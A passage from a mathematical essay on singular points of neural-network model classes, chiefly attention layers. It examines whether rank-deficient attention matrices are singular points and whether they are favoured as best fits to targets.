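| t ↦ (t², t³) | the cusp | the origin | t = 0 |

Real attention heads, like the kq model, are degenerate at every parameter. With d = 512 and a = 64, the matrix C that changes K and Q without changing A accounts for 4,096 of the 65,536 degrees of freedom in the key and query weights. A trained head therefore sits at a degenerate parameter whatever its rank.

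The amount of degeneracy is more informative. If K has rank r and Q has rank s, first-order changes to the two factors can move KᵀQ in d(r + s) − rs independent directions. This number is 61,440 when both ranks are 64, 60,992 when one of them falls to 63, and 60,543 when both do. When a < d, extra degeneracy beyond the constant redundancy from C occurs exactly where the attention matrix is rank-deficient, which is also where the set of matrices is singular. The two notions of singularity therefore apply to the same heads here. They differ again when a = d. In the kq model, where a = d = 1, the setting k = q = 0 is more degenerate than the others, but the zero function is still a smooth point of the function space.

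A third set that can have singular points is the surface in weight space to which idealised, continuous gradient descent confines a network with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero). *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) studies this surface. For each hidden neuron, the sum of squared incoming weights minus the sum of squared outgoing weights stays constant during training, and these constants define the surface. It is singular where zero weights cut one or more neurons off from both input and output. If the starting weights are chosen at random, the probability that the surface has any such points is zero. This result concerns neither the model class nor the Fisher matrix, so it isn't evidence for or against premise 2.

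### Singular points under a regular parametrisation

The crossing curve is singular without any degenerate parameter. Shahverdi and colleagues show that real architectures can behave this way too. Their example is a convolutional network, which applies the same short list of weights, called a filter, at several positions of its input. It takes five numbers and has the filter (w₁, w₂, w₃) in the first layer and (v₁, v₂) in the second:

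f(x) = v₁σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃) + v₂σ(w₁x₃ + w₂x₄ + w₃x₅), with σ(z) = z² + z.

They checked with computer algebra that the parametrisation is regular away from the zero function, meaning that only weight settings that give the zero function can be degenerate. Almost every function comes from only one weight setting, but 2σ(3x₃) comes from two. One has w₃ = 3 and v₁ = 2, the other has w₁ = 3 and v₂ = 2, and all other weights are zero. These settings are far apart in weight space, and two sheets of the five-dimensional model class cross at the function they both give. Each sheet has five tangent directions there, two of which are common to both sheets. The tangent space therefore has at least eight dimensions, more than the model class's five, so the function is a singular point.

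Their general theorem covers convolutional networks of any depth with a single filter per layer, if the activation σ is a generic polynomial of sufficiently high degree with σ(0) = 0. Every singular point except the zero function is such a crossing. Each sheet is smooth by itself, so looking only near one of the two weight settings does not reveal the crossing. Because of this example and its converse, Shahverdi and colleagues call the two notions of singularity "different and incomparable".

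Evidence about training therefore has to be sorted by whether it concerns function space or parameter space. A theorem that the Bayesian posterior concentrates near highly degenerate parameters would not explain a preference for these crossings. A large tangent space at a function also does not imply that gradient descent slows down at the weights that produce it. Shahverdi and colleagues describe the effect of different types of singular point on optimisation over high-dimensional sets as largely unknown.

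### Are singular points submodels?

Marchetti and colleagues observe that singular points of model classes frequently correspond to subnetworks, and suggest that this may indicate a preference for simpler models. Premise 2 needs only the claim that submodels are singular. The converse, that every singular point is a submodel, matters if attraction to singular points is to count as a preference for simplicity.

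Both directions hold for linear networks with a bottleneck, but the first fails for convolutional networks. Setting only v₂ = 0 in the example above removes a weight and leaves a simpler function, such as 2σ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). Only one weight setting produces this function, so it is a smooth point. A submodel is singular only if one can shift the nonzero part of one filter and undo the shift in a later layer.

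Fully connected networks with polynomial activations behave differently. For example, a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons can compute c₁σ(p·x) + c₂σ(s·x), where p and s are pairs of weights and σ(z) = z³ + z². It has six weights, and its model class has six dimensions in a seven-dimensional space of polynomials. If c₂ = 0, the second neuron contributes nothing and s has no effect on the function. But the derivative with respect to c₂ is σ(s·x), which does depend on s. Every choice of s therefore gives a tangent direction at the same function, and together these directions span all seven dimensions. The function is singular because the tangent directions at a smooth point would span only six. The converse also holds in this network, since Shahverdi and colleagues computed all the singular points of the closure and found only functions that a single neuron can produce.

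They extended the first direction to deeper networks, under conditions far from practice. The layer widths must satisfy a bottleneck-like condition, and the activation polynomial must have more nonzero coefficients than the model class has dimensions. They only sketched an extension to other activation functions, and they listed softmax among the cases still to be treated. They left open whether every singular point of a nonlinear fully connected network is a submodel.

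Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, answered it in the negative. The counterexample is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and two outputs, in which every hidden neuron squares its input. Consider the pair of outputs (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². The network can compute x² and y² in the first hidden layer, square their sum and their difference in the second, and output the results. It can also start from (x + y)² and (x − y)². Half their sum is x² + y² and half their difference is 2xy. The second layer squares both, and the outputs follow from the identity

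(x² + y²)² − (2xy)² = (x² − y²)².

Up to permuting and rescaling neurons, these are two of exactly three ways to compute the function. The third requires complex weights. The network has twelve weights and four rescalings that don't affect the function, so its model class has eight dimensions. Together, the first-order changes at the two real weight settings span nine dimensions, so the function is a singular point. Yet every neuron is active, no two neurons duplicate each other, and all the weight matrices have full rank. Graziani proves that no network with fewer neurons or a tighter bound on the rank of a weight matrix can compute the function or approximate it arbitrarily well. He calls such points exceptional singularities.

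Graziani also identifies three possible sources of exceptional singularities for a broad class of networks whose activations are powers of the input. The parametrisation can have extra degeneracy, as at a cusp; separate families of weights can compute the same function, as at a crossing; or weights can go to infinity while the function converges, as they did for x²y. All his examples are crossings. He confirmed nineteen of them in exact arithmetic, all in networks with two consecutive squaring layers, and derived another from a known result in algebra, for a network with a single hidden layer of fourteen neurons and the activation z⁸. The construction with squaring layers relies on one square being the difference of two others. A polynomial version of Fermat's Last Theorem rules out the same relation for cubes and higher powers, and Graziani conjectures that exceptional singularities disappear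 once the activation degrees are high enough for the given widths.

These examples don't contradict premise 2, because rank-deficient attention layers could all be singular even if some other networks have singular points of full rank. They do weaken the more general argument that singular points explain simplicity. If training favored points because they are singular, it should also favor functions like Graziani's, which need the whole network. A preference for submodels would have to come from something more specific than singularity, such as the many ways of switching an idle neuron back on.

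## Which attention layers are singular points

Because the lightning head X ↦ VXXᵀAX is polynomial, we can use algebra to determine exactly whether premise 2 holds for it. Henry and colleagues did most of this work. Their list of singular points is correct for heads whose dimension a equals the token dimension d, but it omits nearly all the singular points for the narrower heads used in practical transformers. Ribot and colleagues added the missing points, and the corrected list supports premise 2 much better than the original.

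### Weights that compute the same function

The output for a token x is the sum of (Vy)(yᵀAx) over all tokens y in the sequence, including x. With two or more tokens, x and y can vary independently, so the function and the polynomial (Vy)(yᵀAx) determine each other. To find which weights give the same function, we therefore need to find how this polynomial factors. Polynomials split into irreducible factors in only one way, up to order and constant factors.

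Row i of the polynomial is (v_iᵀy)(yᵀAx), where v_iᵀ is the i-th row of V. If A has rank 2 or more, yᵀAx is irreducible, because it could only factor into one term in y and one in x, (kᵀy)(qᵀx), and then A would equal kqᵀ, which has rank 1. So the irreducible factor containing x determines A up to a nonzero constant, and the remaining factors determine V up to division by the same constant.

If A = kqᵀ, row i becomes (v_iᵀy)(kᵀy)(qᵀx), with two factors in y. When V has rank 2 or more, two of its rows are not proportional, and kᵀy is the only factor in y that they share, so A and V are still unique up to rescaling. When V also has rank 1, say V = hvᵀ, the output for token x is

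h (qᵀx) Σ_y (kᵀy)(vᵀy).

Here k selects the feature of y that sets the attention score, and v selects the feature of y that the head passes on. Lightning attention multiplies these two features, so swapping k and v doesn't change the function. Apart from rescaling, this swap is the only way that different parameters can give the same nonzero function. If A or V is zero, the function is zero whatever the other one is.

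Henry and colleagues proved this classification, though one step of their proof is wrong as stated. They start from the terms that involve a single token, (Vx)(xᵀAx), and claim that xᵀAx is irreducible when A has rank above 1. This fails for A = diag(1, −1), where xᵀAx is a difference of two squares and so factors. The classification still holds because the terms with two different tokens are enough to prove it, and Ribot and colleagues use only those terms.

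### The dimension of the model class

The dimension follows by counting. The matrices A of rank at most a form a set of dimension a(2d − a), V adds dd′, and the rescaling removes one. For a ≤ d, the model class therefore has dimension

2ad + dd′ − a² − 1.

For a > d the cap has no effect, and the dimension is d² + dd′ − 1. In the small example with d = a = 2 and d′ = 1, the formula for a ≤ d gives 8 + 2 − 4 − 1 = 5, in a surrounding space of dimension 40. For a head with d = 512 and a = d′ = 64, it gives 94,207, compared with 98,304 weights. The difference of 4,097 comes from 4,096 redundant degrees of freedom in K and Q, plus one for the rescaling.

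*Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) describes where the model class sits inside the large space. Each monomial in the output for a token contains one coordinate of that token and two coordinates of a single token, which may be the same token or a different one. In the small example, this leaves 10 of the 20 cubic monomials for each output. The coefficients also repeat from one output position to another, and the coefficients of the one-token monomials are sums of those of the two-token monomials. These linear relations leave six free coefficients, and one equation of degree four reduces the dimension from six to five.

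That equation has a simple meaning. Let a₁ and a₂ be the columns of A. The part of (Vy)(yᵀAx) that multiplies the first coordinate of x is Q₁(y) = (vᵀy)(a₁ᵀy), and the part that multiplies the second is Q₂(y) = (vᵀy)(a₂ᵀy). These are two quadratic forms in two variables with a common linear factor. If Q_i = α_i y₁² + β_i y₁y₂ + γ_i y₂², they have a common factor over the complex numbers exactly when

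(α₁γ₂ − α₂γ₁)² = (α₁β₂ − α₂β₁)(β₁γ₂ − β₂γ₁).

For larger d and a single output row, there are d such forms. They share the factor vᵀy, and Alexandr and colleagues show that their other factors span a space of dimension at most a. The number of equations grows quickly. With d = 3, two tokens, a = 1 and d′ = 1, each output needs 45 quadratic and 10 cubic equations besides the linear ones.

### The theorem of Henry, Marchetti and Kohn

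The theorem of Henry and colleagues applies to one lightning layer with at least two tokens, d ≥ 2, and at least one of a and d′ above 1. According to the theorem, the singular points of the model class are the functions with

rank(A) · rank(V) ≤ 1,

so A and V both have rank 1, or one of them is zero. The boundary points are the functions with A = kqᵀ and V = hkᵀ, where the same vector k appears in both matrices. The model class also contains all its limit points, so every target has at least one closest function in it. (The two-neuron network in the previous section lacks this property.)

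The equation for the small example confirms the first claim. Both sides are products of 2 × 2 minors of the coefficients of Q₁ and Q₂. If Q₁ and Q₂ are proportional, all three minors vanish, and so does the gradient of the equation. If they are not proportional, a short calculation shows that the gradient is nonzero. When V is nonzero, the two forms are proportional exactly when the columns of A are, so exactly when A has rank at most 1. This agrees with the theorem because V has only one row here.

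The boundary comes from the difference between real and complex weights. Suppose a layer must multiply the first coordinate of each token by Σ_y (y₁² + εy₂²). For ε < 0, the quadratic form is a difference of two squares and splits into two real factors, so suitable real weights k and v exist. For ε > 0, the factors are complex, so no real head can compute the function, however large a is, even though the function satisfies every polynomial equation of the model class. At ε = 0, the form is y₁², the two factors coincide, and the function lies on the boundary.

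The boundary points differ from the other singular points in weight space too. If k and v point in different directions, the function has two weight settings, and two sheets of the model class cross there. As v approaches k, the two settings merge. Once they have merged, adding a small vector p to k and subtracting it from v changes the product (kᵀy)(vᵀy) only to second order. This holds for every p, so the parametrisation has d degenerate directions instead of the usual one. In her *Neuromanifolds* talk slides, Kohn accordingly distinguishes crossings from cusps in lightning attention and identifies the cusps with the boundary points.

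To prove the theorem in general, Henry and colleagues treat weights that differ only by rescaling as one point and apply a standard criterion from algebraic geometry. Under their version of the criterion, a function is singular exactly when it has more than one weight setting or its only setting is degenerate. The first case comes from the swap, and the second from the merging of k and v.

### The inference to a low-rank bias

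Henry and colleagues only suggest a bias towards "(extremely) low-rank functions", and they limit the suggestion to a single lightning layer. The word "extremely" fits because the singular points in their theorem have rank at most 1.

The theorem concerns only the shape of the model class, and the paper proves nothing about gradient descent or nearest points. It relies on Watanabe's 2009 book on singular learning theory for the claim that singular points attract training, and on a 2006 paper by Amari, Park and Ozeki for the observation of such a bias. Ribot and colleagues note that the singularities in that literature belong to the parametrisation. They add that the learning plateaus Amari and colleagues studied don't make a singular point a local minimum of the loss.

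Even if the attraction were real, the theorem as published would predict the wrong degree of rank deficiency. The median heads in Lee's measurements need dozens of components to capture 90% of the variance. Under the original list, a head with a = 64 and an attention matrix of rank 30 is a smooth point, like one of rank 64. An attraction to rank 1 can hardly explain a moderate deficit, unless training stops long before the matrix reaches rank 1.

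### Heads narrower than the token dimension

The condition rank(A) · rank(V) ≤ 1 doesn't involve *a*. This is suspicious, because whether a matrix is a singular point of a set of bounded-rank matrices depends on the bound.

The gap is in Henry and colleagues' criterion for when a function is a smooth point. The full criterion requires that a single weight setting gives the function, that there is no degeneracy at that setting, and that the space of weights is itself smooth there. They leave out the last requirement. They also define the map from weights to functions on all d × d matrices A, where that requirement holds automatically, so their proof covers heads with a = d. When a < d, the permitted matrices A are those of rank at most a, and this set has singular points wherever the rank is below a.

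Ribot and colleagues add this source of singular points in an appendix and get a different answer for 1 < a < d. In this range, a function is singular exactly when some A of rank at most a − 1 can express it. If A has rank a, the weights are unique up to rescaling, the set of permitted matrices is smooth at A, and the parametrisation has no extra degeneracy, so the function is a smooth point.

#### An example with d = 4 and a = 2

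Take d′ = 2. Let A have a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and let V have rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The head sends a token x to the pair

(x₁ Σ_y y₁², x₁ Σ_y y₁y₂),

where subscripts denote coordinates. Here rank(A) · rank(V) = 1 · 2 = 2, so by the original theorem this is a smooth point. The model class has dimension 16 + 8 − 4 − 1 = 19.

Adding a small multiple of any single-entry matrix to A gives a matrix of rank at most 2, which the head permits. The multiple can be positive or negative, so the 16 entries of A give 16 directions in which the function can move both ways. The entries of V give 8 more. There is one overlap, because increasing the top left entry of A has the same effect as scaling up V, which leaves 23 independent directions. A smooth point of a 19-dimensional set can have only 19, so the function is singular.

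The count changes if A has a second 1 on the diagonal, next to the first, which gives it rank 2, the maximum for this head. A small change to any one of the four entries in the bottom right 2 × 2 block would then raise the rank to 3, so to first order A can move in only 12 directions. With 8 directions from V and one overlap, the total is 19, the dimension of the model class.

The same count works for other sizes. At almost every layer with rank(A) < a and V nonzero, there are d² + dd′ − 1 independent directions, which is (d − a)² more than the dimension of the model class. The exceptions are the points with A = kqᵀ and V = hkᵀ, where the weights themselves are degenerate. In the example, those points still have 20 independent directions, one more than the dimension of the model class.

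#### The corrected list

The table gives the singular points for two or more tokens and d ≥ 2, leaving aside the zero function.

| Head | Singular points |
|---|---|
| a = d | A and V both of rank 1 |
| 1 < a < d | all layers with rank(A) at most a − 1 |
| a = 1, d′ > 1 | layers with V of rank 1 |
| a = d′ = 1, d > 2 | layers with A = kqᵀ and V a multiple of kᵀ |
| a = d′ = 1, d = 2 | none |

The theorem of Henry and colleagues doesn't cover the cases with a = d′ = 1. In these cases, A and V always have rank 1, so almost every function has two weight settings and the swap doesn't make the model class cross itself.

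Practical heads belong in the second row. For these heads, a nonzero function is singular exactly when it is rank-deficient, and premise 2 is a theorem for one lightning layer. The correction makes the set of singular points much larger. With d = 512 and a = d′ = 64, its dimension rises from 1,597 on the original list to 93,310 on the corrected one, only 897 less than the dimension of the model class.

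In the theorems, V can be any d′ × d matrix. In a real transformer, an output matrix follows V, and the head width limits the rank of their product, just as it limits the rank of A. This limit is usually below the token dimension. When it is, the same criterion implies that a head is also singular if the rank of the product is below the limit.

The corrected result is still a weak basis for explaining the measurements. A layer is singular only if its rank deficit is exact, and the deficits in trained heads are approximate, so trained heads are almost certainly smooth points. Being near a singular point doesn't distinguish them either, since even an untrained head is fairly close to a matrix of lower rank. The number of tangent directions also doesn't single out very low ranks, since with d = 512 and a = 64 it is the same at rank 63 as at rank 2. The local shape of the model class does change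 with the rank, and whether a layer can be the best fit for many targets depends on that shape.

### A single token

With only one token, the output is (Vx)(xᵀAx). Replacing A by its symmetric part S = (A + Aᵀ)/2 doesn't change the output, so the function no longer determines A. Each output coordinate is a linear form times a quadratic form. Alexandr and colleagues show that, with complex weights, the quadratic forms that occur are exactly those of rank at most 2a. Ribot and colleagues add that, with real weights, the number of positive eigenvalues of S is at most a, and so is the number of negative eigenvalues.

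For d = 2 and d′ = 1, every real cubic in the two coordinates of x has a real linear factor. A single-token head with a = 2 can therefore compute all of them, so its model class is a four-dimensional linear space without singular points. With two tokens, the same head is the small example above, which is singular wherever A has rank 1.

In larger heads, a singular point can have an attention matrix of full rank. If a > 1 and 2a < d, Ribot and colleagues find that the singular points are the layers where S has rank at most 2a − 1. These include every layer with a rank-deficient A, but also some where A has full rank a. For example, take d = 5, a = 2 and A = diag(1, 1, 0, 0, 0). A is symmetric, so S = A, and the layer is singular because S has rank 2, which is below 4. Yet no real A of rank 1 gives the same function, because S has two positive eigenvalues.

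If a < d ≤ 2a, the complex equations don't restrict S. The closure of the model class is the same as for a head with a = d, and for d′ > 1 its singular points are the layers where V has rank 1 and S has rank at most 2. The layer from the example with d = 4 and a = 2 has a V of rank 2, so with a single token it is a smooth point of the closure. The cap still affects the real model class, because S cannot gain a third positive eigenvalue.

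Single-token lightning attention has no direct counterpart in practice. With only one token, softmax gives that token a weight of 1, so the output is Vx regardless of A.

### Softmax, several heads, skip connections and depth

For nonzero functions, softmax removes two sources of singular points, the swap and the merging of k and v. When a < d, the cap on the rank of A remains a source, so rank-deficient layers stay singular, including those where A and V both have rank 1. Henry and colleagues proved that with softmax and at least two tokens, a nonzero function comes from only one pair (A, V), which rules out both the rescaling and the swap of k and v. If all tokens equal x, the head averages identical vectors and returns Vx, which determines V. Inputs with different tokens then determine the scores and hence A.

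They stop at this uniqueness result, and Ribot and colleagues name softmax attention as a next step. But a short calculation repeats the example's count of directions for softmax attention. When all tokens equal x, the output is Vx, so any nonzero first-order change of V again changes the output. Now let B be a first-order change of A. With two tokens x and y, the output for x is a weighted average of Vx and Vy, and the weights depend on (x − y)ᵀAx. B leaves the weights unchanged for all x and y only if B = 0. So a softmax layer with V nonzero has no degenerate directions in A and V, even when A and V both have rank 1.

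If rank(A) is below a, any single entry of A can be raised or lowered without leaving the model class, as before. The function can then move in d² + dd′ independent directions, although the model class has dimension 2ad − a² + dd′. The excess is again (d − a)², so for a < d the model class is not smooth at a rank-deficient softmax layer. The functions are no longer polynomials, so "singular" here has this geometric meaning rather than one based on polynomial equations. In this sense, premise 2 holds for a single standard head. This result doesn't directly cover models that rotate queries and keys by position, because their scores depend on more than A.

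The output of a lightning layer with several heads is still a polynomial. Henry and colleagues point out that permuting the heads does not change the function, but they leave the geometry to future work. The function also does not always determine the rank of each head. If two heads have the same V, their sum depends only on A₁ + A₂, so pairs of attention matrices with different ranks can produce the same function.

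A skip connection adds the input to the output, so one layer computes X + VXXᵀAX. This shifts the whole model class by a fixed function, so the same layers remain singular. The rescaling symmetry also remains, since multiplying A by a nonzero number and dividing V by it leaves VXXᵀAX unchanged. Henry and colleagues expect the skip connection to break this symmetry and make the weights generically unique, but for one layer this can't be right. In deeper networks the effect is less simple, because later layers also process the added input.

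For stacked lightning layers without skip connections, Henry and colleagues determined which weights agree for almost all functions, but not the singular points. Let L_{i−1} be the product of the value matrices of the layers before layer i. The attention matrix A_i affects the output only through

M_i = L_{i−1}ᵀ A_i L_{i−1}.

With three or more tokens, the function determines the M_i and the product of all the value matrices up to rescaling if this product is nonzero, every M_i has rank at least 2, and no M_i after the first is skew-symmetric (equal to minus its own transpose). M_i can have lower rank than A_i if an earlier value matrix has lost rank, so a later head can behave like a low-rank one even when its own attention matrix has full rank.

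They also derived the dimension for networks whose inner layers all have the same width. If all l layers have d × d matrices K, Q and V, the dimension is (l + 1)d² − l, while there are 3ld² weights. In a deep network there are therefore nearly three weights for every dimension. (The paper puts the ratio at 3/2, because it counts only half of the weights.)

For stacked softmax layers, they conjecture that the M_i and the product of the value matrices are unique for almost all functions. They tested this on two-layer networks with three tokens, head dimension 2 and token dimensions from 3 to 10. For each network, they counted the independent directions in which the outputs on 250 random inputs could move, and the count always matched the conjectured dimension. These tests used random weights, where singular points would not show up. Extending premise 2 to deep networks would require showing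 that lifting the rank cap on a deficient layer gives the function more independent directions than the dimension of the whole model class.

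## Whether the best fit to a target is a rank-deficient layer

When heads are narrower than the token dimension, the rank-deficient layers are the singular points, at least for a single layer. Premise 3 can then be read geometrically, without considering gradient descent. On this reading, it holds if the function in the model class nearest to the target is a singular point for a large share of targets.

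A smooth point of the model class can be nearest to a target only if the line between them is perpendicular to the class. Marchetti and colleagues argue that the set of targets to which a singular point is nearest can have more dimensions than the set for a smooth point, which makes the singular point "more likely to solve the optimization problem".

They write only that the set can be larger. Ribot and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, it isn't larger for lightning attention.

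### Voronoi cells, tangent cones and normal cones

The Voronoi cell of a function f in the model class is the set of targets h for which no function in the class is closer to h than f is. Ribot and colleagues also define a local Voronoi cell, which only requires that no function in the immediate neighbourhood of f is closer to h. The local cell is at least as large as the ordinary one, and it is more relevant to training because gradient descent only uses information about the loss near the current function.

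A model class has proximity bias towards a submodel if the local Voronoi cells of the submodel's functions together contain a ball of targets, however small. For polynomial models, if we draw the target from a Gaussian distribution on the function space, a local best fit lies in the submodel with positive probability when there is proximity bias, and with probability zero otherwise.

Whether f can be a local best fit depends on its tangent and normal cones. The tangent cone at f consists of the directions in which one can move from f while staying, to first order, in the model class. Unlike a tangent space, it can contain a direction without its opposite. The normal cone consists of the directions that make an angle of at least 90° with everything in the tangent cone. If f is a local best fit to h, then h − f must lie in the normal cone, because otherwise a small step within the model class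 would bring f closer to h. Enlarging the tangent cone shrinks the normal cone, so f can be the best fit for fewer targets.

At a smooth point of an m-dimensional model class, the tangent cone is the m-dimensional tangent space. If the function space has dimension n, the normal cone has dimension n − m. Now take a submodel of dimension p that contains only smooth points. Its local Voronoi cells together have dimension at most p + n − m, which is less than n if p < m. A submodel of lower dimension can therefore have proximity bias only through points where the model class isn't smooth or comes to an edge. To this extent, Marchetti and colleagues are right to look at singular points. (If p = m, the submodel fills a solid part of the model class, and there is always proximity bias towards it, for the trivial reason that targets close to that part have their best fits in it.)

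### The cusp and the crossing

The cusp (t², t³) behaves exactly as the argument requires. Take a target (−c, b) with c > 0. Its squared distance to the point (t², t³) exceeds its squared distance to the tip by

2ct² − 2bt³ + t⁴ + t⁶.

For small t, the first term outweighs the others, so the difference is positive. The tip is therefore a local nearest point for every target to its left, which is half the plane. For the target (−1, 1), it is also the nearest point overall. For (−1, 3), the tip is only a local nearest point, since the squared distance is 10 to the tip but 8 to the point (1, 1).

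Cifuentes, Ranestad and colleagues (2018) computed the ordinary Voronoi cells of this curve in *Voronoi Cells of Varieties*. The tip's cell is two-dimensional, and its boundary is a curve of degree four. The cell of the smooth point (4, 8) is the line segment from (28, 0) to (−26, 18), which has no area.

The curve y² = x²(x + 1), which crosses itself at the origin, behaves in the opposite way. It leaves the origin in the directions (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Every nonzero vector makes an acute angle with at least one of these, so the normal cone at the origin contains only zero. The origin is therefore a local nearest point only when the target is the origin itself.

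The tangent cone can explain the difference, because it is a half-line at the cusp and two full lines at the crossing, while the tangent space is the whole plane at both. *Voronoi Cells in Metric Algebraic Geometry of Plane Curves* (Brandt and Weinstein, 2019) distinguishes further types of singular point. The Voronoi cell has dimension two at a cusp or an isolated point, one where two branches touch without crossing, and zero at an ordinary crossing. At a smooth point of a plane curve it has dimension one, so a singular point can be the best fit for more targets than a smooth point, for about as many, or for fewer.

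Proximity bias doesn't need a singular point either. In the model w²x, slopes can't be negative, so the zero function is an endpoint of the model class, and it has proximity bias without being singular. Like the cusp, this endpoint can be left in one direction but not in the opposite one.

### Matrices of bounded rank

The zero matrix is the tip of the cone of matrices of rank at most 1, so one might expect it to behave like the cusp. Let M be a nonzero target with largest singular value σ, and let u and v be the corresponding unit vectors, so that uᵀMv = σ. Moving from the zero matrix to tuvᵀ changes the squared distance to

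‖M − tuvᵀ‖² = ‖M‖² − 2tσ + t².

Moving from the zero matrix to tuvᵀ, where u and v are unit singular vectors of the target with singular value σ > 0, reduces the squared Frobenius distance to the target by 2tσ − t². This is positive for every t between 0 and 2σ, so the zero matrix is never a local nearest point for a nonzero target. The tangent cone at zero contains −B whenever it contains B, and its members span the whole space of matrices, so the normal cone there contains only the zero matrix.

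For any rank cap r, suppose B has rank below r and differs from the target M. Let u and v be the top left and right singular vectors of M − B. For small positive t, the matrix B + tuvᵀ is closer to M and still has rank at most r. So a rank-deficient B can be a local best fit to M only if B = M.

The Eckart–Young theorem of 1936 gives the overall best fit to a matrix M among matrices of rank at most r. This fit keeps the r largest singular values of M and sets the rest to zero. For r = 2, the best fit to diag(5, 2, 1) is diag(5, 2, 0). The result has rank below r only if M does. Marchetti and colleagues cite the theorem for this set of matrices, which is the model class of a two-layer linear network. They don't mention that, by the theorem, a smaller network is never the best fit to a target it can't represent exactly.

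Cifuentes and colleagues also describe the Voronoi cell of a matrix B of rank exactly r. It contains the matrices B + W where the rows and columns of W are orthogonal to those of B, and no singular value of W is larger than the smallest nonzero singular value of B. As B approaches a matrix of lower rank, the cell shrinks to a point. The best fit therefore tends not to be nearly or exactly rank-deficient, because the singular values it keeps are at least as large as those it discards.

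The best rank-64 approximation to a 768 × 768 Gaussian random matrix has a stable rank of about 50. GPT-2's attention matrices are the same size and also have rank at most 64, but their stable rank is about 20 after training, compared with about 30 for a random product of the same shape. If a trained attention matrix were simply the best rank-64 approximation to a random target, its stable rank would be higher than before training, not lower.

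All this measures distance by the sum of squared entries, but training data define their own distance. Cifuentes and colleagues point out that the Eckart–Young theorem fails for symmetric matrices if the distance counts each off-diagonal entry once instead of twice. But the local argument works for every inner product. Rank-1 matrices span the whole space, so at least one has a nonzero inner product with M − B, and adding a small multiple of it to B, with the right sign, reduces the distance.

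### Idle neurons

Ribot and colleagues extend the local argument to networks without attention. Suppose one neuron is idle in a fully connected network with one hidden layer. We can give this neuron any incoming weights and small outgoing weights of either sign, so we can add or subtract a small multiple of any function that a single neuron can compute. These functions span the function space (or a dense part of it), so the normal cone is zero. A smaller network is therefore a local best fit only to the targets it represents exactly, whatever the activation function.

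In the networks that Shahverdi and colleagues studied, functions with an idle neuron were singular because there were many ways to switch the neuron back on. The many tangent directions that make a submodel singular thus also prevent it from being a best fit.

Deeper networks are harder to analyse because later layers transform the idle neuron's output. Ribot and colleagues rule out proximity bias towards networks with an idle neuron in every hidden layer when the activation functions are continuous, which includes ReLU. They rule out proximity bias towards networks with one idle neuron in any single hidden layer when all the activation functions are analytic and the one in that layer isn't a polynomial. They also rule out proximity bias towards convolutional networks with shorter filters, under assumptions about the activation function similar to those of Shahverdi and colleagues.

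The question remains open for polynomial activations of low degree. Ribot and colleagues conjecture that proximity bias does not occur when idling the neurons lowers the dimension of the model class. They tested 10,768 small networks by computer. Idling the neurons lowered the dimension in 7,698 of them, and in each of these the number of tangent directions at random points was large enough to rule out proximity bias.

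### Attention with several tokens

Ribot and colleagues prove, by counting dimensions, that a lightning head with at least two tokens and 1 < a ≤ d has no proximity bias towards any lower rank.

Suppose that A has rank s < a. By the earlier count, the function can then move both forward and backward along d² + dd′ − 1 independent directions, except at layers with A = kqᵀ and V = hkᵀ. At a local best fit, h − f must be perpendicular to all of these directions, so in a function space of dimension n it lies in a subspace of dimension n − (d² + dd′ − 1).

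The layers of rank s themselves form a set of dimension 2sd − s² + dd′ − 1. Adding the two numbers gives an upper bound on the dimension of the set of targets with a local best fit of rank s:

(2sd − s² + dd′ − 1) + n − (d² + dd′ − 1) = n − (d − s)².

Because s is less than d, this set has zero volume. For d = 4, a = 2, d′ = 2 and s = 1, it has at least nine fewer dimensions than the function space. For d = 512 and a = 64, it has at least 201,601 fewer at rank 63 and at least 261,121 fewer at rank 1. So the lower the rank, the more special a target has to be, which is the opposite of a bias towards extremely low-rank functions.

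The layers with A = kqᵀ and V = hkᵀ have fewer tangent directions, but there are also few of them, so the count still leaves a gap of (d − 1)(d + d′ − 2), which is at least 1. The zero function can be a local best fit only to targets perpendicular to every function in the model class.

These results also cover the singular points. For a > 1, every singular function has an attention matrix of rank below a, so there is no proximity bias towards any of them. For a = 1 and d′ > 1, the only function of lower rank is the zero function, and the singular points are the layers where V also has rank 1. The count leaves a gap of (d − 1)(d′ − 1) in this case, but with only one output (d′ = 1) the gap is zero and the count no longer rules anything out.

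### The exception with one output

When a = d′ = 1, we can write A = kqᵀ and V = vᵀ. The output for a token x is

(qᵀx) Σ_y (vᵀy)(kᵀy) = (qᵀx) Σ_y yᵀSy, with S = ½(vkᵀ + kvᵀ).

The matrix S can't be positive definite if d is at least 2, because any nonzero u perpendicular to v gives uᵀSu = (vᵀu)(kᵀu) = 0. More precisely, S = ppᵀ − rrᵀ with p = (v + k)/2 and r = (v − k)/2, so S has at most one positive and at most one negative eigenvalue.

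Now let d = 2, and let the target have the same form but with S = diag(1, 0.2). No head of this kind can represent it, because S would need two positive eigenvalues. If we keep q at its true value and measure distance by the Frobenius norm, the closest permitted S is diag(1, 0), at a distance of 0.2, so v and k are parallel. They remain parallel in the best fit after small changes to the target, such as replacing 0.2 by 0.25 or rotating the matrix slightly. The same happens in a whole region of targets, so there is proximity bias towards the layers where S has rank 1.

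If the target matrix has diagonal entries of opposite sign, as in diag(1, −0.2), the quadratic form splits into two real factors, so the head can represent it exactly with v and k that are not parallel. An edge therefore separates the matrices that S can equal from those it can't, and the best fits to targets beyond this edge lie on it, as with the nonnegative slopes. For d = 2, the closure of the model class is smooth apart from the zero function, so singular points can't explain the bias. For d > 2, the layers on the edge are also singular, but the proof by Ribot and colleagues relies on the edge.

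The region of targets can be open but small. With d = 3, the best fit to the target diag(1, 0.2, 0.1) is S = diag(1, 0, 0), but the best fit to diag(1, 0.2, −0.1) is diag(1, 0, −0.1), which has rank 2. The best fit has rank 1 only if every other eigenvalue of the target is zero or has the same sign as the largest one. A random symmetric matrix almost never meets this condition when d is large.

This exception does not support premise 3 as an explanation for low-rank attention. The attention matrix A = kqᵀ has rank 1, the maximum for a head with a = 1, whether or not v and k are parallel. The matrix that loses rank is S, which combines key and value weights. Practical heads also have dozens of dimensions and outputs rather than one of each.

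### The single-token cases

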